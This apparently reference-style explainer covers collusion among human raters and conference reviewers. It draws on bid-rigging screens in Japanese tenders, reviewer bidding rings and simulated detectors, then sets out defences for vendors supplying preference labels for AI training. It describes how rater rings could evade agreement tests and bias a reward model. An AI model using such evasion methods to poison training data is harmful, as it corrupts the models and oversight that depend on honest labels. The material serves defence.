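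Auditors can check whether other people could make an honest rater fail a given test. This can happen when a screen flags whole teams, and a ring could then warn a member who wants to leave that they will be flagged anyway. Testing pairs of raters is safer, but only while raters cannot see one another's answers. Otherwise, a ring could copy an honest rater's labels and make that person look like a member. A screen that weights old labels as heavily as new ones also discourages people from leaving a ring, because years of honest work might not clear them.

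### When a screen deters and when it only reshapes

Cartels can learn to pass safe tests too. In the model, if the penalty is large enough, a cartel that survives a safe test will pass it nearly every time, so a market without flags may still contain a cartel. Whether the test deters collusion depends on what the cartel must give up to pass.

In one example, two firms have the same costs and must each spend money to prepare a bid. Without a screen, their best plan is for both to bid the maximum price. The authority then introduces a screen that flags firms whose bids are nearly tied too often. To pass, the cartel has to lower the winning price in some tenders, which reduces the future profits that keep its members loyal. If the firms were only just patient enough to collude before, the cartel collapses. More patient firms may keep colluding at somewhat lower prices.

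Ortner and colleagues see signs of adaptation in about 400 tenders held by the Japanese city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009. The lowest two bids were almost never close, as if the firms were keeping them apart to avoid a screen for close bids. That pattern is suspicious too, because a competitive firm whose rivals were never close behind would charge a little more, since it could still win. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gap could also come from a go-between who told each firm what to bid.

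### What firms did after learning that they had failed

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, tested adaptation directly, using Japanese public works tenders in which firms compete on quality as well as price. Their screen is a version of the near-tie test. Firms that narrowly win on the combined score should bid the same price, on average, as firms that narrowly lose. Cartels can break this pattern because, if they choose a firm with modest quality to win, the better firms have to bid much higher prices to lose.

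The researchers tested more than 4,000 firms and picked 240 that clearly failed. They sorted these into 26 groups of firms that often bid together, paired the groups, and chose one group from each pair at random. In February 2019, they sent letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups, explaining the test and showing each firm its own results.

Among firms that had failed this version of the test, narrow losers in the groups that got letters asked for 2.0% more than narrow winners before the letters and 0.3% more afterward. In the groups without letters, the gap fell from 1.9% to 1.4%. A difference this large between the two drops would arise by chance about 5% of the time. A second version of the test also became less able to detect collusion, but that change could easily have been due to chance.

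Kawai and Nakabayashi conclude that the firms kept colluding and concealed the evidence. Winning bids stayed at around 95% of the buyer's secret maximum price, while losing firms bid above the maximum more often. This guaranteed that they would lose and removed them from the near ties that the test examines. But bidding above the maximum is almost the same as not bidding, which is another well-known sign of rigging, so firms that adapt to one screen can get caught by another.

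The letters came from researchers and threatened no penalty, so firms might respond differently to a competition authority. Kawai and Nakabayashi mention two financial scandals in which the suspected behaviour stopped soon after newspapers reported it. Their experiment still supports having an independent reviewer, rather than the accused rater, examine the full details of a test.

### Why strangers should not be able to trade reviews

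Colleagues who collude can rely on trust, but some reviewers look for partners they have never met. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* describes their public posts on platforms such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X. The posts name a conference and usually a subject area. Each partner promises to bid on the other's paper and give it a high score.

In theory, a one-off deal of this kind should fail. Once two reviewers have each other's papers, inflating the partner's score takes effort and risks punishment, but doesn't improve the review the partner writes. Both therefore do better by reviewing honestly, however valuable an acceptance would be. Since each can foresee this, neither has a reason to post an offer, bid on the other's paper, or give a stranger proof of misconduct by revealing which paper is theirs.

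People do post, and the likely explanation is that they expect to meet again. Major conferences have deadlines every two to three months, and authors see the reviews of their own papers. (The model assumes that they can tell whether their partner was one of the anonymous reviewers.) A partner who breaks a promise loses future favours and may lose their reputation in the group. The model predicts that a partnership can last if

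δ ≥ (d × s + e) / b + c / (a × b).

Here δ is how much the next round is worth compared with this one, including the chance that the partnership continues. The benefit of receiving one inflated review is b, and writing one takes extra effort e. The conference detects an inflated review with probability d and imposes a punishment s. The loss from using up a bid is c, and the chance that the bid succeeds is a.

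Suppose the punishment is five times as large as the benefit of an inflated review, a bid offsets 2% of that benefit and succeeds 31% of the time, and the chance of detection is 10%. If writing the inflated review by hand takes effort equal to 40% of the benefit, the right-hand side is 0.96. If an AI model cuts that effort to 8%, the right-hand side falls to 0.64. With δ at 0.85, the partnership survives only if it uses AI.

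With the study's standard values, the average partnership cannot last once the chance of detection exceeds 11.3%, or about 14% if the partners value the future as much as the present. In a simulation of 20,000 reviewers with different motives, a detection chance of about 7.9% was enough to end most collusion. The simulated colluders competed with one another for the same papers and became easier to detect as their number grew. These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed punishment, and halving it would raise the 11.3% to 22.6%.

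### Detection and damage in a simulated conference

The study also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom colluded. It tried four kinds of detector, each set to flag no more than 5% of honest reviewers, and graded them by their F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged people who are colluders, and recall is the share of colluders who get flagged. A score that combines the two runs from 0, for a detector that finds no colluders, to 1, for a perfect detector. In the main comparison, no detector scored above 0.322. The best detector searched for pairs of reviewers who had bid on each other's papers. Against colluders who hid these bids among ordinary ones, it had a precision of 53% and a recall of 23%.

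Detectors did better in some other tests. At the same 5% limit, the best score rose to 0.416 when colluders added more ordinary bids, because those bids created extra links with other authors. At a 10% limit, the best score against undisguised pairs was 0.567. The 5% limit was slightly too strict for this detector to work well, because 6.8% of honest reviewers had bid on the paper of someone who had also bid on theirs. But against colluders who combined several disguises, no detector scored above 0.228 at any limit.

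*Looking for Bidding Teammates* takes these low F1 scores as a sign that conferences are far from the detection rate that would end collusion, but an F1 score cannot be compared with a probability of detection. The detector that scored 0.322 flagged 23% of the colluders, above the 11.3% threshold. But nearly half of the people it flagged were honest, so a conference could not punish anyone on that evidence alone.

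A single pair of colluders raised their papers' chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. With the strongest strategy, colluders took 70 of about 1,500 acceptances from honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations. This implies that each replacement was on average about 0.04 standard deviations worse than the paper it displaced. Both were close to the acceptance threshold, where a small change in score decides the outcome. Conference-wide averages would not reveal the collusion, and all the harm fell on the people who wrote the 70 displaced papers.

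These results come from a simulation because no conference publishes its bids and assignment records. The researchers matched the number of papers, the scores and the acceptance rate to public figures, but had to assume how much colluders value an acceptance or fear punishment. The simulated colluders always choose the best response, while real ones may be clumsier and easier to catch. None of the detectors used the timing of bids, and none simply counted bids. The posts show that people look for partners, but not how many find one or keep their promises.

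### Would paid raters keep their promises?

A dishonest label takes only a click, but a rater normally can't see how anyone else voted, so colluders can't easily check that their partners kept the deal. An outsider who pays for labels has the same problem and would have to trust the raters or ask for proof, such as screenshots, which an investigator might later find. A developer can make such deals riskier by never showing raters one another's answers.

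Raters who collude to earn a bonus for agreement don't need to trust each other to keep the deal. The payment rule gives each of them a reason to keep it, because anyone who breaks it loses their own bonus. The argument that one-off deals fall apart therefore doesn't apply to them.

### Coordination that leaves almost no trace

In the earlier pool of 1,000 raters, ordinary variation hid a ring of 20 that coordinated on 5% of items. Only about 6 of the ring's 114 shared judgments were coordinated, and honest raters would have matched on about 4 of those anyway. Even if an auditor knew which 6 to check, honest raters would match on all of them 8% of the time. Without that knowledge, the auditor would need about 6,700 shared judgments, nearly 60 times the ring's 114, before the excess agreement reached three standard deviations.

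The same ring could still affect the trained model. It supplies 2% of the labels on its target, which would move an even split among raters to 51% in the ring's favour. If the reward model fits this shift exactly and the penalty strength λ is 0.1, as in the example at the start of this reference, the trained model would produce the ring's kind of response about 1.5 times as often as the alternative. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the reward model would have to learn the pattern from about 300 labels.

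Other kinds of collusion leave even less evidence in the labels:

| Case | Why tests of agreement miss it | What might still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ring members never judge the same items | They have no shared judgments to compare | Their combined influence on a known target |
| Everyone who does a certain kind of work colludes | There is no honest group to compare them with | Labels from trusted outsiders |
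| Members follow a rule that many honest raters also follow | They look like people with similar tastes | Messages, payments or a tip |
| Each account gives only a few labels | No account has enough data to test | Shared devices or payment details |
| Members return favours on another project or platform | Each dataset contains only half of the exchange | Records from both projects |
| The developer kept only merged labels | The individual votes are gone | Evidence from outside the dataset |

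### Banning reciprocal assignments

AAAI's ban on two-cycles that result from mutual bids applies without proof that anyone colluded. For its 2027 conference, AAAI also put a heavy penalty on two-cycles that arise without mutual bids, for example in a narrow field with few qualified reviewers. A banned two-cycle could still appear if the organisers have to add emergency reviewers after the main assignment runs.

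In the simulated conference, a similar rule reduced the success rate of undisguised pairs (the share of collusive bids that led to the intended assignment) from 31.2% to 25.7%. The reduction is small because the rule applies only when both partners get the assignments they want. If each succeeds 31.2% of the time and the two outcomes are independent, both succeed only 9.7% of the time, and the rule then cancels just one of the two assignments. One partner can still do the other a favour and have it returned at the next conference. The rule had almost no effect on the strongest strategy, whose success rate fell from 67.3% to 66.5%, but it left match quality for honest reviewers essentially unchanged.

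A ring of three can avoid two-cycles by reviewing one another's papers in a circle. Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2022), in *Combating Collusion Rings Is Hard but Possible*, found that standard assignment methods typically produce many short cycles. Avoiding them is NP-hard even in some simple settings, which means no known method is fast in every case. But they also proved that an assignment without short cycles always exists under some realistic conditions, and their quick approximate method gave excellent matches in practice. However, if a conference bans only cycles of up to four people, a ring of five can still form one.

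### Adding chance to the assignment

Randomized assignment limits the probability that a reviewer gets a particular paper, however high their matching score. With a limit of about 35%, the success rate of the strongest strategy in the simulation fell from 67.3% to 31.1%, while honest reviewers kept 96.8% of their match quality. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* cites earlier research that put the loss of quality higher, at 5% to 15%. Adding the ban on two-cycles reduced the success rate only slightly, to 30.8%.

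Randomization may also make it harder for partners to police each other. An author whose partner never reviews their paper can't tell whether the partner failed to bid or bid but wasn't assigned the paper. Without randomization, a faithful partner who used the strongest strategy would miss the paper at three conferences in a row only 3.5% of the time, so three misses would be a good reason to end the deal. With randomization, the same partner would miss three in a row 33% of the time.

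Colluders who want no more than a 10% chance of dropping a faithful partner after a run of bad luck would have to wait for seven misses in a row. But in the model, a partner who can miss more than five times before losing the deal does better by never bidding, so no limit works. This conclusion depends on the 10% figure. If the colluders accepted a 20% chance, a limit of five would work.

The researchers advise conferences to announce the probability limit, because this will make it harder for colluders to trust one another. The Japanese experiment suggests that announcing a statistical test could have the opposite effect. *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes another defence designed to work without secrecy, which changes how a conference collects and uses bids. In the paper's experiments, the system withstood colluding reviewers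 who knew exactly how it worked and could see its inputs, and it matched reviewers to papers about as well as ordinary systems did.

### Limiting the weight of colluding labels

Robust aggregation combines judgments so that a few dishonest ones cannot change the result much. For scores, a simple method is to take the median, or middle score. If three honest reviewers give a paper 4, 5 and 5 and two colluders give it 9 and 10, the average is 6.6 but the median is 5. If a third colluder's 10 replaces one of the honest 5s, the median jumps to 9. A low score from an honest expert who alone notices a serious flaw also has little effect on the median.

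When raters choose between two responses, the equivalent is a majority vote, which protects contested items poorly. Taking each vote from a different vendor hardly helps. In the earlier example with three random raters per item, a ring that made 10% of the judgments raised the chance that its preferred response won from 21.6% to 30.9%. If the same ring works for one of three equally large vendors, and each vendor supplies one vote per item, the ring can never have two votes on the same item. Its preferred response still wins 30.4% of the time, because one vote is enough when the two honest raters disagree.

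Where raters choose their own tasks, limiting how many labels each person can give on one topic may do more. Suppose 2,000 comparisons mention a certain company and each gets three labels. Twenty colluders who seek out these comparisons could give 300 labels each and supply all 6,000. With a limit of ten labels per person, the same ring could supply only 200, or 3.3%. The platform has to know which topics need a limit, and a ring can get around the limit by using more accounts.

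### Paying raters by comparing their answers

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. The matching bonus described earlier is the simplest related scheme, and two raters can collect it if both always choose the first response.

Some later rules remove this shortcut by also comparing answers to different questions. For example, a rater might gain one point for matching a partner on a shared comparison, but lose one if the rater's answer to one comparison matches the partner's answer to an unrelated one. If the platform shows everyone the responses in the same order, two raters who always choose the first response match both times and earn nothing. Honest raters who match on 65% of shared comparisons and 50% of unrelated ones earn 0.15 points on average.

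Raters can still beat the rule with a joint strategy that depends on the item. If two raters always choose the longer response, they match on every shared comparison but on only half of the unrelated ones. They earn 0.50 points on average, more than three times as much as honest raters, without judging quality.

Pairing people at random in a large pool makes this much less attractive. Suppose always choosing the longer response matches an honest rater's answer 55% of the time. A ring member who does this earns 0.50 with a fellow member but only 0.05 with an honest partner. The strategy earns more than honest rating only if more than 22% of possible partners belong to the ring. This protection disappears if members can find out which comparisons they share, because they can then use the strategy only on those and answer honestly elsewhere. A small bonus for honesty also does little against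 an outsider who pays more for a dishonest label.

### What a rating vendor can adopt

| Rule | Can a vendor use it? | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on two-cycles | Only where raters check or rank one another's work | Larger groups and favours returned on another project |
| Random assignment | Yes, for work that many people can do | A standing agreement to favour one target |
| Keeping colleagues off the same items | Yes | Rings that span several teams |
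| Limits on labels per topic | Yes, if it can sort items by topic | Rings with many accounts |
| Median or majority vote | Yes, if each item has several raters | Influence on contested items |
| One vote from each vendor | No, the developer has to arrange it | Influence on contested items |
| Peer prediction with random partners | Yes, if some items have several raters | Large rings and payments from outside |

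Random assignment is the most useful starting point. It should reduce quality less for a vendor than for a conference, because most people in a general pool can compare two everyday chatbot answers. It only works if the vendor also limits how often raters can skip items. It protects less well in specialist work, where pools are smaller. With three random raters per item, five colluders in a pool of 1,000 would hold a majority on about 1 item in 17,000. In a pool of 20 Portuguese speakers, five colluders would hold a majority on 14% of items.

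A vendor could also watch the public groups where people trade accounts or look for partners. In the model of reviewer recruitment, monitoring such groups and punishing people who post in them is the only measure that works before anyone bids.

But prevention can make detection harder. If a vendor never gives two colleagues the same item, the team of 20 goes from 114 shared judgments to none, and an auditor can no longer test whether its members agree too often. The vendor can avoid this by still giving colleagues a small block of common items and leaving those labels out of training.
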